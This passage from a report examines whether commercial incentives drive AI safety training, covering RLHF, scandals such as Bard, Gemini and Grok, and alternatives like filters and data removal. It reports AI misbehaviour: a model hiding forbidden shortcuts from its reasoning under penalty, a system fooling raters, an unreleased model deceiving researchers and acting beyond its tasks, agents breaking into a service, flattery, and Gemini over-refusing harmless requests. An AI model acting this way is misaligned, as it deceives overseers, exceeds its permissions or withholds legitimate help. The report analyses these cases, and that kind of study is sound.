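| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) | Preventing it could make autonomous models less useful |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | Makes models more dependable |
| Safer alternatives to current model designs | 2 (3%) | Unlikely to improve products soon |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 (3%) | Could help with privacy law and prevent damaging leaks |
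| Building misaligned models to study | 1 (1%) | Risks bad publicity and could become evidence of negligence |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Controlling models that might be misaligned | 0 | Little publicity value, but could allow wider use |

Human feedback, the category companies published most about, fits the critics' argument well because it makes a model easier to sell as well as safer. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that were ready to use over more speculative ones. The category's 39% share covers both kinds, including AI feedback and proposals in which two models debate while a person judges, so the share for ordinary RLHF is smaller.

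Incentives don't explain every number in the table. Honesty would be very valuable to customers, but only three papers address it. Research into models' internal workings came second, despite its less direct commercial benefit. The researchers suggest that Anthropic's history and values may explain this better than its incentives do.

Counting papers is also a poor way to measure spending. A paper might represent a week's work or a year's, and companies have good reasons to keep some research secret, such as to avoid teaching attackers how to defeat a safeguard. The count missed some relevant work, including Google DeepMind's papers on how AI systems interact, which didn't meet the search criteria. The totals come from a corrected version dated September 2024, because errors in the researchers' code had excluded papers from the original.

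The study is now more than two years old, so its counts of zero don't describe current research. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more work on controlling untrusted models if outsiders showed that it was promising. But they thought research on safer designs, deliberately misaligned models and interactions between AI systems might progress slowly without outside funding.

### Visible failures and hidden ones

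The expected-cost formula from the loss-avoidance argument can be extended to show why companies might neglect hidden failures:

expected cost = N × p × d × c

N is still the number of uses and p the chance of a harmful output. The new term, d, is the chance that someone notices the failure and traces it to the company, and c is now what it costs the company when that happens. Suppose an insult costs the company $100 whenever a customer notices, and customers notice 90% of the time. A subtle error in a financial model costs the company $1,000 when someone finds it, but people find only 1% of such errors. The expected cost is $90 per insult and $10 per error, so the company will fix the insults first, even if the errors do far more damage to customers.

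Under the formula, the company can also save money either by making failures rarer or by making them harder to notice. Training on people's approval can make failures harder to notice by accident. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked like grasping.

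Casper and colleagues also explain why a developer might not discover such a problem in a language model. Developers often check a reward model by training a language model with it and asking people to rate the results. If people couldn't recognize a mistake during training, they will probably miss it during the test too. Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF seems to improve average performance, but that its effect on a model's worst behaviour is unclear.

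Preference data is especially poor at capturing rare dangers because a vote doesn't record how much better one answer is. Suppose one style of answer is slightly more pleasant than another 99% of the time and dangerous the other 1%. Even if raters recognize every dangerous answer, the pleasant style wins 99% of the votes. An expert's rubric can correct this, but only if the developer pays for examples in which the danger appears.

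Penalties can also hide failures. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 200 of 1,000 tasks, and the developer can see 150 of them in its written reasoning. The developer penalizes every shortcut visible there, and the number visible falls to 50. The model may still take all 200 shortcuts, with 100 fewer appearing in its reasoning. The developer would then see a quarter of them instead of three-quarters, and could mistake the drop for success.

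This case shows how a developer can improve a visible measure while making the underlying behaviour harder to detect. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes models hide shortcuts, because this was an error in one training run and the penalty wasn't a human rating. Google's response also counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument. The company looked for the unmentioned shortcuts, published the result and gave it as a reason for not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer that only wanted its models to appear well behaved would have had little reason to do this.

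Disclosure could strengthen that reason. Casper and colleagues want companies that use RLHF in high-stakes products to tell the public or auditors how they chose and trained their raters, how they tested the reward model and the finished model, and how they will monitor failures after release. Customers could then reward careful work, and auditors could examine details too sensitive to publish.

### Cheap methods that fail together

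Because human feedback is commercially appealing, companies may also come to rely on methods that share the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* by asking which of seven conditions could make each fail. They judged that companies would readily pay for RLHF because it makes models helpful and reduces behaviour companies already want to avoid, such as insults.

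Combining several imperfect methods can be very effective if they fail independently. If each of ten methods has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, and the company gains nothing from the other nine.

Dung and Mai found that the cheapest methods shared almost all their weaknesses. These methods were RLHF, AI feedback and a technique in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if, for example, a model learned to pretend during training, or if judging an answer was about as hard as producing it. More expensive proposals shared fewer of these weaknesses. One would replace today's AI agents with a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Dung and Mai doubt that private developers will pay for such a system, because it would probably be less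 capable than rivals' models for the foreseeable future, so they suggest public funding.

Their comparison, which they call exploratory, rests on theoretical judgement. It covers only ways of training or designing a model and leaves out monitoring and testing, which might catch some of the shared failures. The argument is strongest as a warning against treating several versions of feedback training as independent protections.

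### Whether RLHF sped up commercial AI

Some critics think both safety researchers and companies gave human feedback too much attention. RLHF began largely as a safety technique, but it helped turn language models into products people would pay for. Those products attracted investment, which the critics say accelerated AI development. In their view, researchers who wanted to make AI safer worsened the race and left less time to solve harder safety problems.

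InstructGPT's early popularity with OpenAI's customers somewhat supports the charge. ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with RLHF, then brought language models to the public.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, answered the critics in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023). He wrote that he still stood behind his reasons for working on the method from 2017 to 2020. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible approaches to alignment would involve people rating a model's actions and training it to produce the highly rated ones. He also expected simple versions to have problems, partly because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate. On this view, researchers needed a working version of the method to study its failures.

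Christiano rejected the assumption that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment, and wrote that research should address real alignment problems. His position is consistent with criticizing later work that mainly made chatbots more pleasant.

The main disagreement is about what would have happened without the early research. A commenter on Christiano's post thought RLHF would probably have been developed anyway. The commenter credited John Schulman's team with building ChatGPT and argued that the team, which already specialized in reinforcement learning, would probably have found RLHF or something equally good. If so, the safety researchers brought the product forward by only a limited time, and most of the later investment would have come without them.

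Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* also disagreed about the amount of money involved. One considered ChatGPT by far the most successful AI product to date and thought it could plausibly have led to $10 billion of investment. Another guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make ChatGPT's contribution 2% to 5%. Both guesses were made soon after ChatGPT's release, so they don't measure its effect on investment in later years. RLHF would account for only part of that effect, since earlier chatbots had also relied on much weaker base models.

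The reply that companies would have developed RLHF anyway weakens both the case against the early research and the case for it. If the research did little to speed up commercial AI, it may also have done little to speed up companies' adoption of a helpful safety technique. It could still have been worthwhile if it gave safety researchers several years to find the method's flaws before companies depended on it. To judge that, we would need to know how much earlier RLHF arrived because of the research and what safety researchers learned in the extra time.

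A method that makes products more useful will probably attract company money without help from the people now deciding which safety research to fund, but work on failures that customers can't see may not.

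## Whether public failures cost companies enough to change training

Some failures become widely known because a user posts a screenshot and newspapers print it. According to the reputation argument, companies pay for human-feedback tuning mainly to avoid this kind of publicity, since one widely shared failure can cost more than years of raters' pay. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, the day Reuters reported a mistake in an advertisement for its chatbot Bard. Model developers paid the data vendor Mercor $559 million in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $100 billion would equal about 90 years of their payments to Mercor.

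The damage can also spread to a company's other products. Someone who sees Google's chatbot give a foolish answer may start to doubt its search engine, email service and cloud business. Gordon (2023) reports in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* that Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said errors like Bard's were why Google had hesitated to announce a rival to ChatGPT. Hennessy said nobody wants to release a system that "says wrong things or sometimes says toxic things".

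Better training can pay for itself even if it only slightly lowers the chance of a scandal. For example, training that costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point avoids $100 million in losses on average. But this reasoning holds only if a scandal would cost billions and the company has no cheaper way to protect itself.

### Six failures compared

| Case | What happened | Visible loss | What the company changed | How long the effect lasted |
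|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, March 2016 | Twitter chatbot posted racist messages | No clear financial loss | Withdrew it within a day | Tay never returned, and reporters still cited it in 2023 |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Told a reporter it loved him and that he didn't love his wife | None, and use of Bing grew | Limited the length of chats | Microsoft began relaxing the limits within days |
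| Google's Bard, February 2023 | Factual error in an advertisement | About $100 billion of market value in a day | Began a programme of outside testing | Shares recovered in about two months |
| Google's Gemini images, February 2024 | Inaccurate historical pictures and refusals of harmless requests | About $97 billion of market value in about a week | Paused images of people and promised better testing | Shares recovered in about a month, but the pause lasted six |
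| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | Reportedly a place in a federal purchasing deal | Deleted posts and removed some instructions | xAI won a defence contract within a week |
| xAI's Grok, early 2026 | Made sexualized images of real people, including children | Temporary bans in several countries | Restricted image editing | Bans ended within weeks, while investigations continued |

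In most of these cases, the company first responded with something faster than retraining. Microsoft blamed Tay's messages on a coordinated attack by users and took the chatbot offline. Tay's successor, Zo, avoided politics and religion so broadly that it also cut off harmless conversations. Tay appeared before developers used RLHF on commercial language models, so the case can't explain spending on raters. It does show that people remember a chatbot scandal, since Reuters was still using Tay as an example of the risks seven years later.

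Microsoft responded to the Bing scandal even more simply, by limiting chats to 5 exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. Its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge*, explained that very long chats could confuse the model. The limit affected few users, since most people found what they wanted within five exchanges and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The affected users soon asked for longer chats. Microsoft soon raised the limits to 6 and 60, according to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the chatbot's strange replies.

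Bing's figures show no sign that the scandal drove users away. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's Bing reaches 100 million daily active users* (2023) reported that Bing reached that number about a month after the chatbot's launch. Microsoft (2023) said that by May, daily installs of the mobile app had quadrupled and Bing's share of searches was growing. All these figures come from the company itself, and the 100 million includes people who never opened the chatbot. Bing might have grown faster without the scandal, but any loss of users was smaller than the gain from the launch.

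### When the tuning caused the scandal

The Gemini case is the most relevant to spending on tuning because Google traced the failure to its own training. Users had found that Gemini sometimes replaced white historical figures with people of other races. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google apologized for inaccurate and sometimes offensive pictures.

Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to avoid violent and sexually explicit pictures of real people and to show a range of people. According to the company's explanation, summarized in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, the tuning failed to account for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range, such as those for a particular historical group. Google said the model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused too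 many requests.

Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch procedures, stronger tests and more red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail. Google didn't bring back images of people until late August, and then only for some paying customers. It evidently considered the problem serious, since it went six months without the feature. But the case complicates the argument that concern for reputation leads companies to do more tuning, because the failure came from tuning meant to prevent an earlier kind of embarrassment. A company in this position needs better examples and tests, and may not need more raters.

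A company can sometimes limit the damage from a public failure without changing the model. *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (2025) tested a strategy in which the company blames outside factors, such as customers misusing the product. The strategy significantly reduced the damage to the company's reputation when combined with expressions of empathy. A company that cares only about its image will choose a sympathetic statement over retraining if it works nearly as well.

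The financial penalty can also fall on someone other than the developer. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of reported responses to AI incidents, includes a California case in which two law firms had to pay $31,000 to the other side after a brief cited cases that AI tools had invented. Because the lawyers hadn't checked the citations, they also took most of the embarrassment.

### What Grok's scandals cost xAI

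xAI is the hardest case for the reputation argument. In July 2025, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and said the cause was a change to the instructions that Grok received, which had been active for about 16 hours, rather than the language model itself. The company removed those instructions. Its owner, Elon Musk, also said that Grok had been too eager to please its users, which is a problem that better tuning could address.

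A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, but the commercial effects were brief. On 14 July, less than a week after the worst posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, on the same terms it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, reportedly dropped xAI from a planned offering because of the scandal, but in September it announced that agencies could buy access to Grok for 42 cents each.

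Governments responded much more strongly to the second scandal. Around the New Year, users of X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. California's attorney general also began an investigation. Under the laws involved, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and the Commission up to 6%.

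X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their bans within about three weeks, after the company promised safeguards. The scandal also helped persuade European lawmakers to ban nudification systems.

Investors and the US government continued to support xAI. On 6 January, with the scandal already in the news, the company announced it had raised $20 billion, above its $15 billion target. Six days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would operate on the department's networks. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI in February.

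The scandals may still have cost xAI money. The investors had probably agreed to most of the terms before the pictures became news, and a purchase by another of Musk's companies is poor evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid. Some business customers may have quietly chosen another supplier. The cost of a scandal also depends partly on what the company had promised. xAI promoted Grok as less restrained than its rivals, so its customers may have been less surprised by offensive outputs than Google's would be.

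### How an event study works

When a company's shares trade publicly, an event study can help separate the effect of an incident from wider market movements. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe the usual method. An analyst first examines past data to see how the company's shares normally move with the market and the rest of their industry. The analyst then uses the market's movement on the day of the news to predict what the shares would have done without it. The gap between the actual and predicted returns is the abnormal return. In a simple version with one market index:

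abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the shares' average return when the market doesn't move, and b is the percentage they usually move when the market moves by 1%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

In the Gemini scandal, for example, Alphabet's shares fell 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, after Google paused the feature, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 0.6% in the same period, according to DP Tribune's *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. If a is zero and Alphabet usually moves 1.1% for every 1% in the Nasdaq, the predicted return is about −0.7% and the abnormal return about −4.7%, or roughly $85 billion, so the wider market explains very little of the fall.

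The 4.7% gap doesn't show that the pictures caused it, because shares also move on other news about the company and sometimes for no clear reason. If Alphabet's daily return typically differs from the prediction by 1.5%, its four-day return typically differs by about 3% (1.5% × √4). The 4.7% gap is then about 1.6 times the typical error, and researchers usually want nearly 2 before they rule out chance.

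Alphabet's shares passed their price from before the scandal in March, after reports that Apple was considering building Gemini into the iPhone. The scandal may still have done lasting harm, since the shares might have risen further without it. But Apple's interest a month later makes it hard to believe that the pictures had ruined Gemini's reputation.

### The $100 billion after Bard's error

The fall in Alphabet's shares after Bard's error was larger and faster, but it is even harder to interpret. In an advertisement, Bard answered a question about the James Webb Space Telescope and wrongly credited it with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger reported that the shares fell by as much as 9% during the day, with trading volume nearly three times its recent average.

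Coulter and Bensinger also reported other news that could have moved the shares. Google's event that morning failed to impress investors and didn't explain how or when Bard would become part of its search engine. A day earlier, Microsoft had shown a version of Bing with a chatbot already built in. Investors had reason to worry that Google was losing ground in search, its most profitable business, even without Bard's error about which telescope had taken a picture.

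The error in Google's advertisement became known just before the company's event, so the daily change in its share price combines reactions to both. An analyst could compare prices minute by minute, but would still have trouble separating investors' reaction to the mistake itself from their reaction to what they thought it meant. The mistake was also evidence that Google had rushed its announcement because it was behind.

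Using an industry index that includes Microsoft also makes Alphabet's abnormal loss look too large. Microsoft's shares rose about 3% that day, probably in part because Google looked weaker. This raised the index, and therefore Alphabet's predicted return, above what they would have been without the news. Johannesson and colleagues describe the same distortion from 2020, when Intel announced delays to its new chips and the shares of its rival AMD rose.

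Microsoft's own demonstration also contained errors. Gordon reported that Bing gave the clothing company Gap an adjusted operating margin of 5.9% instead of 3.9%, and predicted that Gap's sales would grow when the company expected them to shrink. A researcher published these mistakes about a week after the demonstration, and Microsoft's shares had no comparable fall. This suggests that factual errors alone did not cause the $100 billion loss, and that investors cared more about which company was winning.

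The incident also had little clear effect on training. Google said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing and pointed to a programme that combined outside feedback with its own tests. This roughly fits the reputation argument, but Google had already planned to start the programme that week.

### Studies of many incidents

Averaging over many incidents reduces the influence of unrelated news. If the typical error is 3% and the true effect of an incident is a 1% fall, researchers need about 35 independent incidents to distinguish the effect from chance, since 1.96 × 3% / √35 is about 1%.

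*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), the broadest event study focused on AI failures, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. On average, the failures lowered the companies' value. Small companies' shares fell more than large ones', and recent failures had a stronger effect than older ones. Investors reacted most to inaccurate results, then to problems with safety, privacy and fairness, in that order. This ranking supports the view that companies tune mainly to make a reliable product, and fits less well with the idea that offensive answers cost them the most.

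*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) gives a much larger estimate. AI incidents at five American financial companies coincided with an average abnormal loss of 21.04%, while the rest of the industry lost 0.13% over three days. With only five companies, one very large loss could account for most of the average. Four losses of 5% and one of 85%, for example, would also average 21%. The finding justifies further study of financial companies, but it can't be used to predict a typical developer's losses.

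Research on other corporate scandals suggests smaller effects. Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023) reviewed earlier event studies in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* and found that misconduct generally lowers share prices by about 1% to 2% in the short term, and more when a company has seriously misstated its accounts. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026) examined 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct and found losses of up to $89.78 million, less than a thousandth of what Alphabet lost after Bard's error. Investors reacted more strongly when the story appeared in influential media, particularly if the misconduct was severe.

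Even these estimates may be too high. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* studied incidents reported from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant effect across the market after correcting for two common problems. Share prices become more volatile around bad news, and incidents that happen at about the same time don't provide independent evidence. Studies of AI incidents need the same corrections, especially since a few large technology companies account for so many of those incidents.

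Investors seem to account for the risk of AI scandals before any happen. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) compared American companies after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, based on earlier ratings of how well they managed environmental, social and governance risks. Over two weeks, poorly rated companies did about 4 percentage points worse than highly rated ones. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most. The study left out technology companies, so it is better evidence about deployers than about developers. It also measured fear of future incidents rather than the cost of real ones.

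A 1% fall in Alphabet's share price in February 2024 would have cost its shareholders about $18 billion, far more than any plausible bill for raters. But a fall in market value affects managers through their own shares, pressure from investors and the cost of raising money, rather than by taking cash out of the training budget. These effects weaken if the share price recovers within weeks.

The studies also exclude most of the incidents that matter here. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared companies' public risk disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents from three databases, but an event study can use only incidents involving publicly traded companies. xAI was private during both of Grok's scandals, so it had no daily share price that could show how investors reacted.

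### The model OpenAI didn't release

A company's willingness to give up revenue may be better evidence of its motives than its share price. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. It had planned to launch the model in October.

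OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, also attributed the cancellation to missed safety standards. OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human assistance, so it gave up a strong selling point by cancelling the model.

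The decision probably cost OpenAI less than it first seems. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so customers already had something new to buy. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Suppose the delay cost $200 million in sales and a public disaster would have cost $10 billion. The delay was then worthwhile if releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised the chance of a disaster by more than two percentage points. An increase that large seems plausible for an agent that deceives people and exceeds its instructions.

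OpenAI's fear for its reputation is only one explanation, though. A model that won't stay within its task is a defective product, because customers can't safely leave it to work alone. OpenAI was also facing dozens of lawsuits, and agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face in July. Some employees no doubt thought releasing the model would be wrong. Withholding it also earned OpenAI some favourable publicity. The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a launch, but it doesn't show which of these concerns was decisive.

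### Reputation and the other motives

A motive is easier to identify when other motives would have led to a different decision. No law obviously required Google to stop Gemini from making odd historical pictures, and the pictures posed little physical danger. Google could have kept the feature running while it worked on a fix. Embarrassment is therefore a good explanation for why Google paused the feature, along with the fact that the pictures were wrong. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update within days also fits the reputation argument, because users had returned more often with the update and no court had intervened.

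The legal explanation is stronger for Grok's sexualized images. X narrowed the feature in stages as governments threatened action, and it tied part of the restriction to places where such images were illegal. Bad publicity had begun earlier but hadn't ended the practice. Legal and reputational motives are hard to separate completely, because a scandal can prompt regulators to investigate.

Public failures clearly do enough damage to make companies rewrite instructions, limit conversations or withdraw features, often within days. The evidence that these failures lead to lasting increases in spending on human feedback is much weaker, because companies don't publish those budgets and cheaper fixes often satisfy the public. Reputation probably matters more to a company like Google, which has valuable older products to protect, than to one like xAI, whose customers expected a less restrained chatbot.

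### The records that could decide it

Developers could answer much of this question from their own records. They could measure lost customers by comparing how cancellations changed after a scandal in countries where newspapers covered it heavily and in similar countries where few people heard about it. If monthly cancellations rose from 4% to 6% in the first group and from 4% to 4.5% in the second, the scandal would account for about 1.5 percentage points of the increase in the first group. Following both groups for a year would also capture any customers who return and any large businesses that have to wait for a contract to end before leaving.

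Budgets would show whether the loss changed training. The relevant figures are hours of paid rating, the number of specialists who write tests, and the computing reserved for safety work, for at least a year before and after an incident. Spending on publicity and filters should be counted separately. Developers increase almost every kind of spending as they grow, so a rise after a scandal is weak evidence that the scandal caused it unless it exceeds the rise at similar companies that had no scandal.

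Comparing different kinds of failure would help show whether companies change training to protect their reputation or to reduce legal risk. If a developer spends more on training after an embarrassing but lawful failure, but not after a dangerous one known only to its lawyers and regulators, reputation is the better explanation. The opposite pattern would favour legal risk. Minutes of the meetings that approved the spending would also help, if they were written without expecting a court to read them.

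## Whether human feedback is the cheapest way to prevent harm

A company that wants to avoid harm has reason to pay for human feedback only if other ways of preventing harm are worse or more expensive. It has at least five alternatives, and most large developers use several at once. In practice, whether human feedback is worth paying for therefore depends on how much extra harm it prevents once the cheaper measures are in place.

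| Measure | What it prevents best | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Subtle failures that people can recognize | Raters' pay, again for each new model | Errors that raters miss, and situations unlike the examples |
| AI feedback | Common failures that a written rule can describe | Writing the rules and checking the grader | Cases where the grader has the wrong idea of a good answer |
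| Filters on inputs and outputs | Recognizable content, such as weapon recipes | A check on every request, and blocked legitimate requests | Disguised requests, and models that users run themselves |
| Removing training data | Specialist knowledge | Lost ability for legitimate users | Skills the model can pick up from other material |
| Written instructions | Faults the developer notices after release | Extra text to process with every request | Users who argue the model out of them |
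| Product limits | Failures tied to one feature or group of users | Lost sales | Safe uses, which the limit blocks too |

### Replacing the rater with a model

AI feedback is the closest substitute for human feedback because it changes only who does the rating in RLHF. It began with *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic's researchers trained an assistant to avoid harm using a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution, instead of human labels about harm.

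The training had two stages. In the first, a model answered harmful requests, criticized its own answers against a principle, and rewrote them. For example, if asked how to read a partner's messages in secret, it might explain how, note that this violates the partner's privacy, and then write a reply that declines and says why. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices became the preference data on harmlessness. People still supplied the judgements about helpfulness.

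Anthropic's researchers had reasons to use AI feedback besides saving on raters' pay. Their previous assistant had tended to dodge difficult requests, and they wanted one that explained its objections. They also wanted to change the rules without collecting new labels. If a company that relies on human feedback revises its policy on medical advice, it has to rewrite its guidelines and pay raters to start again. With AI feedback, it can edit a few sentences and rerun the grader.

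AI labels are much cheaper than human labels, and the gap has grown. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a human preference label cost $0.67 and an AI label $0.06, a ratio of about 11. The human figure was based on Google Cloud's list price of 11 cents per 50 words, applied to a 304-word example. It left out the cost of training raters or hiring experts, and the AI figure left out the cost of setting up the grader. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in its November 2026 edition, puts a human label at $1 to more than $10 and an AI label at less than one cent, which makes the ratio at least 100, and more than 1,000 for the most expensive human labels.

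On some tasks, cheaper AI labels work about as well as human ones. A statistical review from April 2026, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that AI feedback can match human feedback for summarizing and dialogue, but has many of the same problems. Adding AI labels to human ones doesn't necessarily help. In one experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a model trained on human labels beat the starting model in 74% of comparisons, compared with 71% for a model trained on both kinds.

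Whether a cheap label is good value depends on the kind of mistakes the grader makes. Suppose each human rater picks the better answer 70% of the time and the raters' mistakes are independent. A majority of five raters is then right 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%. Suppose an AI grader is right 80% of the time, but its mistakes all come from preferring the longer answer. Asking it 25 times doesn't correct them, because it gives the same answer each time. At $1 a label, the 25 people cost $25 and the grader less than a cent, so nobody would use the people for every comparison, but they could be worth paying for a small sample that shows where the grader goes wrong. Real raters' mistakes aren't independent, because many raters prefer answers that agree with them and sound confident, so a large panel has less of an advantage than in this example.

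### What people still do

Written principles have become more important at Anthropic since 2022. The current version, *Claude's Constitution*, describes itself as the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave and says it plays a crucial role in training. Many people inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models. Claude also writes much of the training material based on it.

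OpenAI has also automated most of the grading. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to handle risky requests. Staff write a policy for each type of risk, such as privacy or illegal activity. A model reads the policy and drafts example answers, a second model removes the unsafe ones, and reward models score the answers during reinforcement learning.

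People then check whether the graders can be trusted. To compare GPT-5 with an earlier model, OpenAI had each model answer about 9,000 risky ChatGPT prompts four times, producing about 36,000 answers per model for the automatic grader. At Lambert's prices, 36,000 labels would cost less than $360 from an AI and at least $36,000 from people. OpenAI recruited people for a smaller check on 2,000 prompts, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, so they could catch cases where the grader followed the policy faithfully but the policy itself was poor. Their verdicts broadly agreed with the grader's.

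People also judge cases where experts disagree about the right answer, such as the conversations about suicide and psychosis that OpenAI's clinicians judged. No written rule settles these cases in advance, and a grader can't be more reliable than the judgements the company uses to check it.

Even designing the training may take fewer people than it used to. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents hadn't trained against. But all ten failures already had public tests. Someone has to notice a new failure and work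 out how to measure it before an agent can reduce it this way.

### Filters, instructions and limits

A developer can put a filter in place within days and apply it to every model it sells. Filters are good at catching content that looks much the same each time, but poor at catching harm that depends on the conversation. Praise for a business plan, for example, is harmless unless the plan is terrible, and a list of forbidden phrases can't detect that. A filter also can't improve a bad answer, only block it or let it through. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* shows filtering as one of several layers in GPT-5's safety design, alongside analysing the input and shaping the model's behaviour.

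Written instructions are even faster, which is why OpenAI and xAI tried them first when GPT-4o began flattering users and Grok praised Hitler. They still cost some money because the model has to process them with every request. If instructions of 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) accompany a billion requests a month, and processing costs $1 per million tokens, the monthly bill is $1 million. Developers can substantially reduce this cost by storing the processed instructions for reuse.

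A company also can't save money by replacing tuning with instructions, because the model depends on tuning to follow them. Even with the best instructions researchers could find, GPT-3 lost most of its comparisons with InstructGPT.

Product limits don't depend on the model's behaviour, so they still work when other safeguards fail. But they are cheap only where the dangerous uses and the profitable uses hardly overlap. Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing chats cost it little, since few people wanted long ones. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for teenagers removed the reason many of them used the app.

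### Removing what the model could learn

None of these last three measures restricts someone who downloads a model and runs it privately, and that user can train the model to stop refusing requests. Removing dangerous material before training looks more durable, because the user can't recover knowledge the model never had.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model it announced in October 2026. British and American government testers had found that the safeguards on its predecessor, Kimi K3, didn't block work on cyberattacks, The Decoder reported. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, and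 the old K3 had solved 33.3%.

The removal therefore took away 9.5 percentage points, while the rest of the new training left the model 47.7 points above its predecessor. One likely reason is that the model builds on K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, so if Moonshot cut only the newer material, the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The new training also covered a great deal of programming. Finding a flaw to exploit it takes many of the same skills as finding it to fix it, so a developer could not remove all of those skills and still have a coding product.

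The 9.5-point drop can still matter, because it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack needs three separate exploits and each succeeds at the tested rate, the chance that all three work falls from 74% to 53%. But an attacker can choose another model, such as DeepSeek's downloadable V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test by Moonshot's count. The removal therefore did more to limit Moonshot's part in an attack than to limit what attackers can do.

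The commercial cost seems to have been modest, since the released model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Comparing the two versions on legitimate security work, such as testing a client's own network, would give a fuller account. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account of the cuts frank, but notes that it appeared in a launch post rather than a technical report.

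Deleting the data also keeps the knowledge from customers with a good reason to want it. Anthropic has listed research on a possible compromise, which confines dangerous knowledge to separate modules inside a model. The developer could switch a module on for a security firm it had vetted and leave it off for everyone else.

### What over-refusal costs

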